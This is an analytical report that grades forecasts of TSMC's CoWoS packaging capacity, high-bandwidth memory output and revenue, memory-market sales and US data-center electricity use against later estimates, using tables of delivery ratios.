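In July 2023, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company could make enough logic dies to meet demand for AI accelerators but could not package them all (*Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2023). He expected the shortage of CoWoS packaging capacity to ease toward the end of 2024. Until then, forecasts of accelerator production depended heavily on how fast TSMC would expand CoWoS.

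### Why packaging set the pace

Moving data between memory and a logic die fast enough takes many short wires packed closely together. Conventional packaging can't fit them densely enough, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) places the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that contains wiring but no transistors.

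*AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes how TSMC makes an advanced package. TSMC starts with a blank silicon wafer, etches holes partway through it, fills them with copper, and builds layers of wiring on the surface. It places finished logic dies and memory stacks on the wiring, melts the solder that joins them in an oven, and fills the gaps with resin. It then turns the wafer over and grinds it down to about a tenth of a millimeter, which exposes the copper on the other side. Finally, it cuts the wafer into separate packages and mounts each on a substrate, the base that connects to the circuit board.

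The "wafers" in a CoWoS forecast are these interposer wafers. As packages get larger, fewer interposers fit on each wafer, so the same capacity can produce fewer accelerators. When a package fails, TSMC also loses the logic die and the memory already attached to it.

Patel and his co-authors called CoWoS the primary limit on accelerator supply and expected it to keep GPUs scarce through the second quarter of 2024. The shortage lasted longer. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025, as TSMC expanded and memory became the scarcest input.

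### Forecasts made in 2023

There are no capacity figures from TSMC, so the best available benchmark is Epoch AI's year-end ranges: 13,000–16,000 wafers per month for 2023, 35,000–40,000 for 2024 and 65,000–75,000 for 2025. The 2025 range is by far the weakest, for a reason explained below.

In mid-2023, the Taiwanese publication DIGITIMES reported that TSMC could process 8,000 CoWoS wafers per month and would reach 11,000 by the end of the year and about 20,000 by the end of 2024 (Tom's Hardware, *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity*). By August, JPMorgan expected 28,000 to 30,000 by the end of 2024 (TrendForce, *CoWoS Production Surges at TSMC*, 2023). The newspaper Liberty Times gave a target of 25,000 (TrendForce, *TSMC Partners with ASE and Siliconware to Boost CoWoS Packaging Capacities*, 2023).

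All three forecasts of TSMC's capacity at the end of 2024 were too low. Actual capacity was 1.75 to 2 times the DIGITIMES figure, 1.4 to 1.6 times the Liberty Times figure and 1.2 to 1.4 times JPMorgan's. DIGITIMES underestimated both the starting level and the growth. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, TSMC finished 2023 with 1.3 times the capacity DIGITIMES expected, then expanded 2.6-fold in 2024, compared with the 1.8-fold DIGITIMES expected.

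The August 2023 forecasts were for the end of 2024, so comparing them with capacity at the end of 2025 makes them look worse than they were. Liberty Times forecast that the industry would have capacity for 30,000 wafers per month by the end of 2024, including 5,000 at suppliers other than TSMC. By the end of 2025, TSMC alone had 2.2 to 3 times the 25,000 to 30,000 forecast in August 2023, but much of that difference came from an extra year of growth that the forecasts didn't cover.

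An accurate wafer forecast would not have guaranteed an accurate chip forecast. JPMorgan's analysts underestimated wafers but still expected TSMC to supply Nvidia with 4.1 to 4.2 million H100s in 2024, far more than Nvidia shipped.

TSMC expanded faster partly because it adapted machines it already had, as well as ordering new CoWoS equipment, which took three to six months to arrive in mid-2023. Zafar reports in *TSMC Boosts AI Packaging Capacity To 15,000 Wafers Per Month Says Report* that TSMC reached 15,000 wafers per month in late 2023 by modifying machines. A report that September had forecast that level for the first half of 2024. TSMC also reused equipment from a production line for InFO, another packaging process. An analyst who looked only at orders for new tools could easily have missed the capacity gained this way.

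Forecasts improved within months. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Boosts CoWoS Production 20% to Meet Surging Demand* cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report from late 2023 that TSMC had raised its 2024 target by 20%, to 35,000 wafers per month. That figure, reported more than a year ahead, was either right or up to 13% too low.

### Forecasts made in 2024 and early 2025

During 2024 some forecasters overestimated year-end capacity instead. TrendForce's figure for the end of that year, nearly 40,000 according to TechPowerUp, was close. But TweakTown's *TSMC to expand advanced packaging capacity at 3 plants* gave an industry estimate of 45,000 to 50,000 by the end of 2024 and 50,000 in 2025. The 2024 figure was too high, and the 2025 figure was too low because it allowed for almost no growth that year.

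Expectations for 2025 then rose quickly. In August 2024 TSMC bought a display-panel factory it could convert. Chen and Shen reported in *TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025* that this would allow 60,000 wafers per month. DIGITIMES's research arm forecast more than 65,000 by the fourth quarter of 2025, plus 17,000 at the packaging companies Amkor and ASE. In October TSMC announced that CoWoS capacity would double in both 2024 and 2025 and that demand would still exceed it. TechSpot reported expectations of roughly 80,000 for 2025 and 140,000 to 150,000 for 2026, up from earlier projections of 100,000 to 120,000 for 2026. Wccftech put the 2025 figure at 90,000.

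By January 2025 the forecasts had come down a little. TrendForce's *TSMC Set to Expand CoWoS Capacity to Record 75,000 Wafers in 2025* (2025) reported that industry sources expected 75,000 that year. SemiMedia's *TSMC to expand monthly CoWoS capacity to 70,000 wafers in 2025* (2025) cited one projection of 65,000 to 75,000 and another, from TrendForce, of 75,000 to 80,000.

The table compares these forecasts with Epoch AI's ranges. Amounts are in thousands of wafers per month at TSMC, and all the delivered figures are estimates.

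| Forecast | Made | Target | Amount forecast | Amount delivered | Delivery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITIMES, via Tom's Hardware | Mid-2023 | End of 2023 | 11 | 13–16 | 1.2–1.5 |
| DIGITIMES, via Tom's Hardware | Mid-2023 | End of 2024 | 20 | 35–40 | 1.75–2.0 |
| JPMorgan, via TrendForce | Aug 2023 | End of 2024 | 28–30 | 35–40 | 1.2–1.4 |
| Liberty Times, via TrendForce | Aug 2023 | End of 2024 | 25 | 35–40 | 1.4–1.6 |
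| Raised target, via Tom's Hardware | Late 2023 | 2024 | 35 | 35–40 | 1.0–1.1 |
| TrendForce, via TechPowerUp | 2024 | End of 2024 | Nearly 40 | 35–40 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Industry estimate, via TweakTown | 2024 | End of 2024 | 45–50 | 35–40 | 0.7–0.9 |
| Industry estimate, via TweakTown | 2024 | 2025 | 50 | 65–75 | 1.3–1.5 |
| Chen and Shen | Aug 2024 | 2025 | 60 | 65–75 | 1.1–1.25 |
| DIGITIMES | Second half of 2024 | End of 2025 | Over 65 | 65–75 | Up to 1.15 |
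| Industry report, via TechSpot | Oct 2024 | 2025 | About 80 | 65–75 | 0.8–0.9 |
| Wccftech | Late 2024 | End of 2025 | 90 | 65–75 | 0.7–0.8 |
| TrendForce, via SemiMedia | Jan 2025 | End of 2025 | 75–80 | 65–75 | 0.8–1.0 |

The largest error in the table is a factor of two, from a forecast made about a year and a half ahead. Forecasts made up to about a year ahead were mostly within 30% of actual capacity, some too low and some too high.

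### TSMC's own growth figures

TSMC gave investors growth rates instead of wafer counts. In May 2024 it announced that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 60% a year until at least 2026, more than quadrupling from its 2023 level (Shilov, 2024, *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026*). If capacity grew by exactly 60% a year from Epoch AI's range for 2023, it would reach 33,000 to 41,000 wafers per month at the end of 2025 and 53,000 to 66,000 at the end of 2026. TSMC appears to have reached the 2026 level about a year early.

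A central forecast of 60% annual growth would have been too low for 2025 by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3. But TSMC had promised "over" 60%, and its other plans already implied more. In 2023 it announced that capacity would more than double by the end of 2024. If capacity only doubled, the 60% average left growth of 43% a year for 2025 and 2026.

Another TSMC figure was out of date by the time it appeared in the press. TrendForce's January 2025 report also quoted Jun He, the vice president in charge of advanced packaging, as projecting growth of more than 50% a year from 2022 to 2026, or fivefold over four years. TSMC had capacity for about 8,000 wafers per month in mid-2023. If it had no more than that in 2022, fivefold growth would bring it to at most 40,000 in 2026, which is roughly what it already had when the report appeared.

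In May 2026 TSMC forecast that advanced packaging capacity would grow more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce. Steady growth of 80% a year would make 2026 capacity about twice what it would be at 50%. These rates are useful minimums but poor central estimates.

### Is the 2025 figure an outcome?

Epoch AI cites TrendForce and the semiconductor forum SemiWiki for its 2025 range. The SemiWiki numbers appear in Nenni's post *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, from about the end of 2024. The post lists 65,000–75,000 for 2025 and 90,000–110,000 for 2026, and marks both with an "e" for "estimate". SemiMedia printed the same ranges on 3 January 2025, explicitly as projections.

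The "delivered" figure for 2025 is a forecast made about a year before the date it describes. Any January 2025 forecast of 65,000 to 75,000 therefore gets a perfect score automatically. The table's ratios for the other 2025 forecasts measure how far each was from that projection, which may differ from what TSMC built. The same source's 2026 range already looks too low, since reports from 2026 put capacity at 120,000 to 140,000.

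The earlier ranges have better support. Zafar's 15,000 in late 2023 and Wccftech's 36,000 in late 2024 were both reports of capacity at the time. For the end of 2025, the closest equivalent is an investors' column, Yahoo Finance's *Prediction* (2025), which in December put TSMC's current capacity at 75,000. The columnist may have repeated the projections from the start of the year.

According to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026), TSMC's Jun He told a conference in August 2026 that the company had nearly doubled CoWoS capacity in each of the past three years. Nearly doubling the 35,000–40,000 estimated for the end of 2024 gives a little under 70,000–80,000 for the end of 2025, which fits Epoch AI's range. But two doublings from the 13,000–16,000 estimated for the end of 2023 give only 52,000–64,000. The two results differ because the outside estimates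 imply that capacity grew 2.2-fold to 3.1-fold in 2024, while TSMC described that year as a doubling too. Either TSMC's executives were rounding down or the outside estimates are somewhat high.

Counting chips gives a more independent check. Epoch AI divides the number of each accelerator produced by the number of usable packages each wafer yields. This gives about 377,000 CoWoS wafers for Nvidia in 2025, 81,000 for Google and 55,000 for AMD. JPMorgan's estimates are close for AMD, at 52,000, and for Nvidia in 2024, at 192,000 against Epoch AI's 187,000. The gap is larger for Google, where JPMorgan estimates 96,000 wafers in 2025 for Google's supplier Broadcom, although that may include chips for other customers.

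According to Epoch AI's figures, the four designers used about 84% of roughly 66,000 wafers per month in the last quarter of 2025, or about 55,000. TSMC must have had at least that much capacity, so its true capacity is unlikely to have been 50,000. These figures don't set an upper limit, because TSMC could also have produced 55,000 wafers by running a capacity of 80,000 at about 70%. The October 2024 forecast of 80,000 was therefore at most about 45% too high, and may have been correct.

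The chip count is more informative about the start of 2025, when TSMC had almost no spare packaging capacity. In many of Epoch AI's simulations for that quarter, the four designers needed more wafers than TSMC could process. That can't have happened, so either the chips were packaged slightly earlier or later than assumed, or capacity was higher. This is evidence that the range for the end of 2024 is not too high, and therefore that the 2023 forecasts were too low.

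### Monthly rates and a year's output

Some forecasts that seem to disagree are the same forecast in different units. In September 2023 analysts expected CoWoS production of 110,000 wafers that year and 250,000 in 2024, according to TrendForce's *Facing CoWoS Shortage, TSMC's Taichung Plant Joins Capacity Support* (2023). A month earlier, JPMorgan had forecast that TSMC would reach 28,000 to 30,000 wafers per month in December 2024. Applying that rate to the whole year gives about 350,000 wafers, which is too high because capacity would be lower in earlier months. If capacity rose evenly from 12,000 wafers per month at the start of 2024 to 29,000 at the end, it would average 20,500 and produce 246,000 wafers over the year, close to the analysts' 250,000.

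Epoch AI's figures imply that TSMC could process roughly 290,000 to 350,000 wafers during 2024. That gives the annual forecast a delivery ratio of 1.2 to 1.4, the same as for JPMorgan's year-end rate.

Growth rates can mislead in the same way. In June 2025 DIGITIMES forecast that TSMC's monthly capacity would grow by 26% in 2026, to 88,000 wafers, which implies about 70,000 at the end of 2025. It also forecast that the industry's annual capacity would grow by 48%, to 1.313 million wafers. Most of the difference arises because the first figure compares monthly capacity at year-end, while the second compares totals for the year. TSMC's average monthly capacity would have been about 54,000 wafers in 2025 and 79,000 in 2026, an increase of 47%. Anyone who read the 26% as growth in annual supply would have badly underestimated how many more accelerators TSMC could package.

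### The 2025 warning of too much capacity

In the same forecast, DIGITIMES considered a CoWoS shortage in 2026 relatively unlikely, citing slower growth in Nvidia's shipments and US limits on exports to China. Two months later, Chen and Chen gave a stronger warning in *CoWoS capacity utilization reportedly only 60% amid AI boom*, relaying reports that TSMC was using only 60% of its CoWoS capacity. People in the supply chain suggested that TSMC had expanded faster than demand, or that Nvidia and other customers had temporarily cut their orders. Chen and Chen also saw signs that TSMC was holding back on buying equipment.

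The 60% figure is hard to reconcile with the number of chips produced. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers used 86% of capacity in that quarter, or about 51,000 wafers per month. For 51,000 wafers to be 60% of capacity, TSMC would have needed a capacity of about 85,000 per month in mid-2025, more than most people expected even by December. More likely, one part of the business had spare capacity. CoWoS comes in several versions, and Epoch AI notes industry reports that inventory was building up in the older CoWoS-S, which Nvidia's Hopper chips use, while the CoWoS-L that Blackwell needs remained in short supply. Epoch AI's estimate is also uncertain because it has to infer when each chip was packaged.

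Forecasters soon became more optimistic again. After Jensen Huang visited Taiwan to secure supplies for Nvidia's Rubin chips, Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for TSMC from 100,000 wafers per month to at least 120,000–130,000, according to iTiger's *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast*. Institutional investors expected 120,000 to 140,000 in 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) estimated 130,000 for the end of the year, but all of these figures are still forecasts.

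| Made | Source | TSMC capacity forecast for 2026, wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | Chen and Shen | 70,000–80,000 |
| Oct 2024 | TechSpot | 140,000–150,000 |
| Late 2024 | Wccftech | 130,000 |
| About the end of 2024 | Nenni | 90,000–110,000 |
| June 2025 | DIGITIMES | 88,000 |
| Aug 2025 | Chen and Chen | About 100,000 |
| June 2026 | TrendForce | 120,000–140,000 |
| Sept 2026 | AsiaAI.FYI | 130,000 |

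The newer forecasts did not steadily converge. If TSMC finishes 2026 at about 130,000, DIGITIMES's June 2025 forecast will have been too low by a factor of about 1.5, and Wccftech's figure from half a year earlier will have been right. DIGITIMES had more information by then but seems to have given too much weight to a brief dip in orders.

If there was a surplus, it did not last into 2026. In June TrendForce reported that CoWoS supply was about 20% short of demand. In July Wei called capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*), and TSMC was reportedly considering a 20% price increase (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). In August Jun He described TSMC as very close to meeting demand, but CoWoS was still in short supply in September, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*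 (Chen, 2026).

An earlier warning of a surplus also proved wrong. The analysts who forecast 250,000 wafers for 2024 said there could be a surplus by the middle of that year, but by the last quarter TSMC had almost no CoWoS capacity left to sell. The predicted date for supply to catch up with demand has repeatedly moved later. Wei expected the shortage to ease around the end of 2024, but by January 2025 TSMC was aiming to balance supply and demand in 2025 or 2026. In June 2026, TrendForce expected the severe shortage only to begin easing by 2027. TSMC built more capacity than the 2023 forecasts predicted, but demand still exceeded it.

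Longer-range forecasts have changed just as much. In February 2025, industry sources expected TSMC to reach 150,000 wafers per month in 2028 or 2029, according to SemiMedia's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity to reach 75,000 wafers/month by end-2025* (2025). By September 2026, AsiaAI.FYI reported that TSMC was planning 260,000 by 2028. The market expected at least 200,000 in 2027, according to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026). But TSMC had not yet decided how to divide the equipment orders among its suppliers, and new machines took at least seven to nine months to arrive.

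## How close were forecasts of high-bandwidth memory output?

As TSMC expanded its packaging capacity during 2025, memory replaced packaging as the scarcest input for accelerators, according to Epoch AI. In the second half of that year, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory.

### Bits, stacks and dollars

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of eight or twelve dies of DRAM, the working memory in ordinary computers, connected by vertical wires through the silicon called through-silicon vias (TSVs). Nearly all of it comes from SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

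Forecasters state HBM supply in bits (or gigabytes), stacks or dollars. The amount of memory in a stack varies. In HBM3E, which became the dominant generation in 2024 and 2025, a stack of eight dies holds 24 gigabytes and a stack of twelve holds 36, so the same number of stacks can contain 50% more memory.

As with accelerators, a revenue forecast can be right even when the quantity forecast behind it is wrong. Suppose an analyst expects suppliers to sell 1 billion gigabytes at $15 each, and they actually sell 750 million at $20. Revenue is $15 billion, as forecast, but there is only enough memory for three-quarters of the expected accelerators.

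HBM also makes up a much larger share of DRAM when measured by revenue than by bits. TrendForce's *HBM Prices to Increase by 5–10% in 2025* (2024) put its price at about five times that of DDR5, the standard memory in new servers and PCs. TrendForce expected HBM to make up 5% of DRAM bits in 2024 but more than 20% of DRAM revenue.

### Forecasts in dollars

The usual figures for the size of the HBM market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, come from Micron. Epoch AI notes that Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025.

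In August 2023, TrendForce's *Suppliers Amp Up Production, HBM Bit Supply Projected to Soar by 105%* forecast revenue of $8.9 billion for 2024, about half of what suppliers went on to sell. The forecast implied revenue of $3.9 billion for 2023, close to the figure of about $4 billion that Micron gave in its *MU Q4 2024 Earnings Call*, but it underestimated growth. TrendForce expected the market to grow 127%, or about 2.3-fold, and it grew about 4.5-fold.

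TrendForce's March 2024 forecast was much closer. *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%* (2024) predicted that HBM's share of DRAM revenue would rise from 8.4% in 2023 to 20.1% by the end of 2024. Micron has put the whole 2024 DRAM market at less than $100 billion, so HBM's $18 billion in revenue was at least 18% of it.

Micron's forecasts for the 2025 high-bandwidth memory market started later and rose quickly. In September 2024, Micron expected a market of over $25 billion. It raised the forecast to over $30 billion in December (*Fiscal Q1 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, 2024) and to over $35 billion in March 2025.

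| Forecast | Made | Target | Amount forecast | Amount delivered | Delivery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, TrendForce | Aug 2023 | 2024 | $8.9 billion | $16–18 billion, estimated by Micron | 1.8–2.0 |
| HBM, Micron | Sept 2024 | 2025 | Over $25 billion | About $35 billion, estimated by Micron | Up to 1.4 |
| HBM, Micron | Dec 2024 | 2025 | Over $30 billion | About $35 billion, estimated by Micron | Up to 1.2 |
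| HBM, Micron | Mar 2025 | 2025 | Over $35 billion | About $35 billion, estimated by Micron | About 1.0 |
| All memory chips, forecast cited by Bajarin | Late 2023 | 2024 | About $130 billion | $165 billion, reported | 1.3 |
| DRAM and flash, model cited by Bajarin | 2024 | 2025 | About $206 billion | $230–240 billion, estimated by Bajarin | 1.1–1.2 |

The first row has a range because Micron's estimate of the 2024 market was $16 billion in December 2024 and $18 billion later.

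In the Micron rows, Micron supplied both the forecast and the result, but Epoch AI's data on chip components offers a partial check. Epoch AI estimates that the four big designers spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and that HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Adding that $20 billion to 2024 memory spending, which was a little over half of that year's total, gives roughly $32 billion for HBM in 2025. Epoch AI based its estimate on the number of chips produced, not on Micron's market figure, so a total of $35 billion is plausible if Epoch AI assumed the right memory prices.

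Suppliers had an advantage over outside analysts because they could see their orders. HBM takes more than two quarters to make, and TrendForce reported in March 2024 that buyers had already placed most of that year's orders and could not cancel them unless the memory failed its tests. By May 2024 SK hynix had sold all of its 2024 HBM output and almost all of its 2025 output, according to Fortune (2024). By December Micron had fixed the volume and price of all its 2025 HBM sales. It still had to raise its forecast for the HBM market three months later, since its contracts gave it little information about its competitors' sales.

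SK hynix gave growth rates instead of market sizes. *SK Hynix swings to profit; sees 60% surge in HBM demand* (Park, 2024) reported that the company expected demand to grow by an average of 60% a year. KED Global's *SK Hynix’s HBM chip orders fully booked; 12-layer HBM3E in Q3* repeated the figure in May 2024, for the "mid to long term". Growth of 60% a year from $4 billion in 2023 would give about $42 billion in 2028. The market had already reached $35 billion by 2025, so growth would have to slow to about 6% a year for the forecast to be right in dollars.

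In April 2025 SK hynix lowered its growth forecast to about 50% a year from 2024 to 2028, according to Asia Business Daily's *HBM4 to Be the Main Product Next Year, Securing Customers and Volume* (2025). The lower rate still implies a larger market because it applies to a higher starting point. Growth of 50% a year from $18 billion gives $91 billion in 2028, more than twice the level implied by the earlier forecast. If SK hynix meant bits, the dollar comparison doesn't apply exactly, but the higher starting point would have the same effect.

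### Forecasts in bits

Nobody publishes how many HBM bits suppliers delivered, so bit forecasts can't be checked directly, but revenue provides a partial check. If HBM revenue grew 4-fold to 4.5-fold in 2024, a forecast of slower growth in bits can only have been right if the average price per bit rose enough to account for the difference.

TrendForce published four different growth figures for 2024 within a year, the first in *AI and HPC Demand Set to Boost HBM Volume by Almost 60%* (2023).

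| Made | TrendForce's forecast for 2024 | Average price per bit needed to match revenue, as a multiple of 2023's |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Demand up 30% | 3.1–3.5 |
| Aug 2023 | Supply up 105% | 2.0–2.2 |
| Mar 2024 | Supply up about 260% | 1.1–1.25 |
| May 2024 | Demand up nearly 200% | 1.3–1.5 |

The average price probably rose somewhat, because buyers were switching to newer, more expensive generations. TrendForce's August 2023 forecast implied an 11% increase for that reason. A doubling is hard to believe, because TrendForce expected the price of HBM3, the main product of 2024, to stay about the same. Both 2023 forecasts were therefore almost certainly too low, but the two from 2024 could be right.

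The number of HBM bits delivered in 2025 is more uncertain. Micron expected HBM to rise from 1.5% of all DRAM bits in 2023 to around 6% in 2025, while TrendForce expected a rise from 2% to more than 10%. Micron put growth in total DRAM bits at nearly 20% in 2024 and a little over 20% in 2025. At those growth rates, HBM bits would have grown about 5.8-fold over the two years under Micron's forecast and at least 7.2-fold under TrendForce's.

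HBM revenue grew almost 9-fold over the same period. If Micron's bit forecast was correct, the average price per bit rose by about half, and revenue exceeded Micron's $25 billion forecast entirely because of higher prices. If TrendForce's was correct, the price rose by only about a fifth and suppliers made considerably more memory. Neither the $35 billion total nor Epoch AI's physical estimate shows which forecast was correct. Epoch AI found that the memory bandwidth shipped in AI chips grew 4-fold to 4.5-fold a year, but bandwidth measures speed rather than capacity, and the ratio between them varies by chip.

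### Quarterly estimates and the dip in early 2025

Suppliers don't consistently report HBM revenue, so Epoch AI estimates the size of the market each quarter from one supplier at a time. It divides that supplier's HBM revenue by Counterpoint Research's estimate of the supplier's market share.

For example, TrendForce's *DRAM Revenue Drops 5.5% in the First Quarter of 2025* (2025) gives figures that imply SK hynix's DRAM revenue was about $10.5 billion in the fourth quarter of 2024. SK hynix said HBM made up 40% of that revenue, which is about $4.2 billion. If SK hynix had 56% of the HBM market, the whole market was $7.5 billion, which is Epoch AI's estimate. A share of 50% would make it $8.4 billion, and 65% would make it $6.4 billion.

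Epoch AI's estimates rise from $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $7.5 billion in the fourth, fall to $6.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025, and rise to $11.2 billion by the end of that year. Their annual sums almost exactly match Micron's totals, but Epoch AI adjusted the quarterly estimates to be consistent with those totals, so the agreement isn't independent evidence.

An error of a few percentage points in market share could produce a dip this size by itself. But TrendForce also reported that HBM shipments shrank that quarter. Samsung's DRAM revenue fell by 19%, mainly because it could no longer sell HBM directly to China and shipped much less HBM3E after redesigning it.

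Samsung had also shipped an estimated 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new US export controls closed that market. Without those sales, the fourth-quarter total would have been $6.1 billion, and the next quarter would have been slightly higher. Some of those stacks would have sold in December anyway, so the rush to ship before the controls may explain only part of the dip.

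Multiplying the weak quarter by four would have given a forecast of $26 billion for 2025, far below the outcome. Micron raised its forecast to over $35 billion during that quarter.

### Supplier approval, China and memory per chip

A supplier can sell HBM for an Nvidia chip only after Nvidia has tested and approved it. In August 2023 TrendForce expected Samsung to catch up with SK hynix, the two to hold about 95% of the market, and Micron's share to fall. Samsung also planned capacity of about 130,000 wafers per month for the end of 2024, compared with 120,000 for SK hynix. But as of May 2024, the yield of the through-silicon via (TSV) process for HBM3E was only 40% to 60%, and some major suppliers had not passed their customers' tests. Samsung could make only limited use of its capacity for HBM3E while it was still redesigning the product.

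Micron gained instead. Its HBM revenue grew by nearly 50% in the quarter to May 2025, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), and reached nearly $2 billion in the next quarter, about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole market. Micron had aimed for its share of HBM to match its share of all DRAM, which was 24% in early 2025, so its target was much closer to the outcome than TrendForce's forecast.

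China was a major buyer of HBM in 2024, and once export controls stopped it from buying, the four US designers' share of world HBM jumped. A forecast that got total HBM output right but assumed China would keep its share would have underestimated the memory available to American companies.

Rising memory per chip had the opposite effect. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, the H200 has 141 and the B300 has 288. A million gigabytes is enough for 12,500 H100s, about 7,100 H200s or about 3,500 B300s. If HBM supply doubles while Nvidia moves from the H200 to the B300, the number of accelerators stays about the same, although each is more powerful.

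TrendForce expected the supply of high-bandwidth memory to exceed demand by 0.6% in 2024, after falling 2.4% short in 2023, and warned that suppliers might build too much. In May 2024, SK hynix's chief executive dismissed fears of a surplus, and so far he has been right. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines.

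### The wider memory market

The market for all memory chips, including ordinary DRAM and the NAND flash used for storage, is a useful check because companies report its revenue more fully than HBM revenue. A forecast from late 2023 put 2024 sales at about $130 billion, and they reached $165 billion, according to Bajarin. Sales were 1.27 times the forecast, a smaller error than the factor of two for HBM alone.

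Another model, published in 2024, projected revenue of about $206 billion in 2025 and $214 billion in both 2026 and 2027. It assumed that prices would settle and growth would stop, as in earlier memory cycles. Bajarin's estimate for 2025, $230 billion to $240 billion, is 12% to 17% higher. TrendForce's 2024 forecast, included in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #HBM*, was more accurate. It put 2025 revenue growth at 51% for DRAM and 29% for flash. Bajarin's estimate implies combined growth of 39% to 45%, which lies between the two.

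The forecast of flat revenue is already wrong for 2026. DRAM alone brought in $97 billion in the first quarter, according to TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note* (2026). Even if quarterly revenue grew no further, DRAM revenue for the year would be 1.8 times the model's forecast for DRAM and flash combined.

Higher prices account for most of the expected revenue growth. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) forecast that the industry would ship about 20% more bits of both DRAM and flash in 2026. Bajarin's current forecast for 2026 revenue is $550 billion to $570 billion, more than twice the 2025 figure. If both forecasts are right, the average price per bit will roughly double. HBM contributes to the shortage of ordinary memory because each HBM bit takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a DDR5 bit.

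When prices move this fast, even forecasts for the current quarter can be far off. In mid-June 2026, analysts expected Micron's DRAM revenue to be $32.3 billion in what appears to be the June to August quarter, 12% more than they had expected in March, according to S&P Global (2026). Micron's total revenue that quarter was $54.2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). If DRAM's share of revenue was still 79%, as in late 2025, DRAM revenue was about $43 billion, a third more than the June forecast.

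### HBM forecasts for 2026 and later

In July 2025 Goldman Sachs cut its forecast for the 2026 HBM market by 13%, from roughly $51 billion to about $44 billion, because it expected prices to fall by at least 10%. TechSoda counts this as a miss, citing the jump in DRAM revenue and suppliers' high profits. Goldman was probably wrong about prices, but revenue from all DRAM is weak evidence about HBM. According to 鲍 (2026) in *美光电话会*, Micron said on its September 2026 earnings call that sharply higher HBM prices for 2027 were narrowing the gap between HBM's profit margin and ordinary DRAM's. Ordinary DRAM had evidently become more profitable than HBM. Grading Goldman's revenue forecast still requires a full-year HBM figure for 2026.

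In December 2024, Micron forecast that the HBM market would reach $64 billion in 2028 and more than $100 billion by 2030. In December 2025, it forecast around $100 billion in 2028, 1.56 times its earlier figure for that year. The 2025 market turned out about 1.17 times as large as Micron had expected. Micron also raised its forecast of growth after 2025 from 29% a year to about 42%, which accounts for the remaining factor of 1.34.

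## How close were forecasts of data-center power and electricity use?

Accelerators use no electricity until someone installs them in a data center, so an electricity forecast depends on a chip forecast and several further assumptions. Most published figures cover all data centers, including those that run websites, email and company databases. Some also include cryptocurrency mining.

Nobody measures the total electricity use of data centers directly. The United States has no complete inventory of its data centers, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, and many utilities only recently began tracking them as a separate kind of customer. Almost every "actual" figure for electricity use is therefore an estimate, often from the organization that made the forecast.

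The longest series of US forecasts comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a government research center. Its researchers estimate how many servers, storage drives and network devices are in service, mostly from market researchers' shipment data. They multiply each number by the device's average power draw and the 8,760 hours in a year, then by power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total electricity use divided by its computing equipment's use. For example, a million servers that average 300 watts use 2.6 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, and at a PUE of 1.5 their buildings use 3.9 TWh.

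### The 2007 and 2016 forecasts

*Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency* (Brown, Masanet and colleagues, 2007) estimated that US data centers used 61 TWh in 2006, more than double the amount in 2000. It projected that use would nearly double again, to more than 100 TWh in 2011, if efficiency kept improving at its then-current pace.

US data-center electricity use did not come close to doubling. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, found that it grew by only 4% from 2010 to 2014, when it reached 70 TWh. That puts 2011 at about 68 TWh. Berkeley Lab has since lowered its 2014 estimate to about 60 TWh, which would lower the 2011 figure too. The delivery ratio for the 2007 projection is therefore between 0.6 and 0.7.

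The main error was in the number of servers. The 2007 projection extended the growth of 2000 to 2006, but shipment growth slowed from 15% a year in the early 2000s to 5% in the second half of the decade and 3% after 2010. The 2008 financial crisis reduced purchases, and virtualization, software that lets one machine do the work of several, reduced the number of servers needed. The assumption about power per server was close. Brown and colleagues expected the most common class of server to draw at most about 330 watts, and test data from 2013 gave the same figure.

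The 100 TWh figure was also conditional on no new efforts to save energy, though the report recommended such efforts. Another scenario, in which operators made cheap changes such as removing unused servers and improving airflow, was 23 TWh lower for 2011. Shehabi and colleagues found that actual use in 2010 was closest to that scenario.

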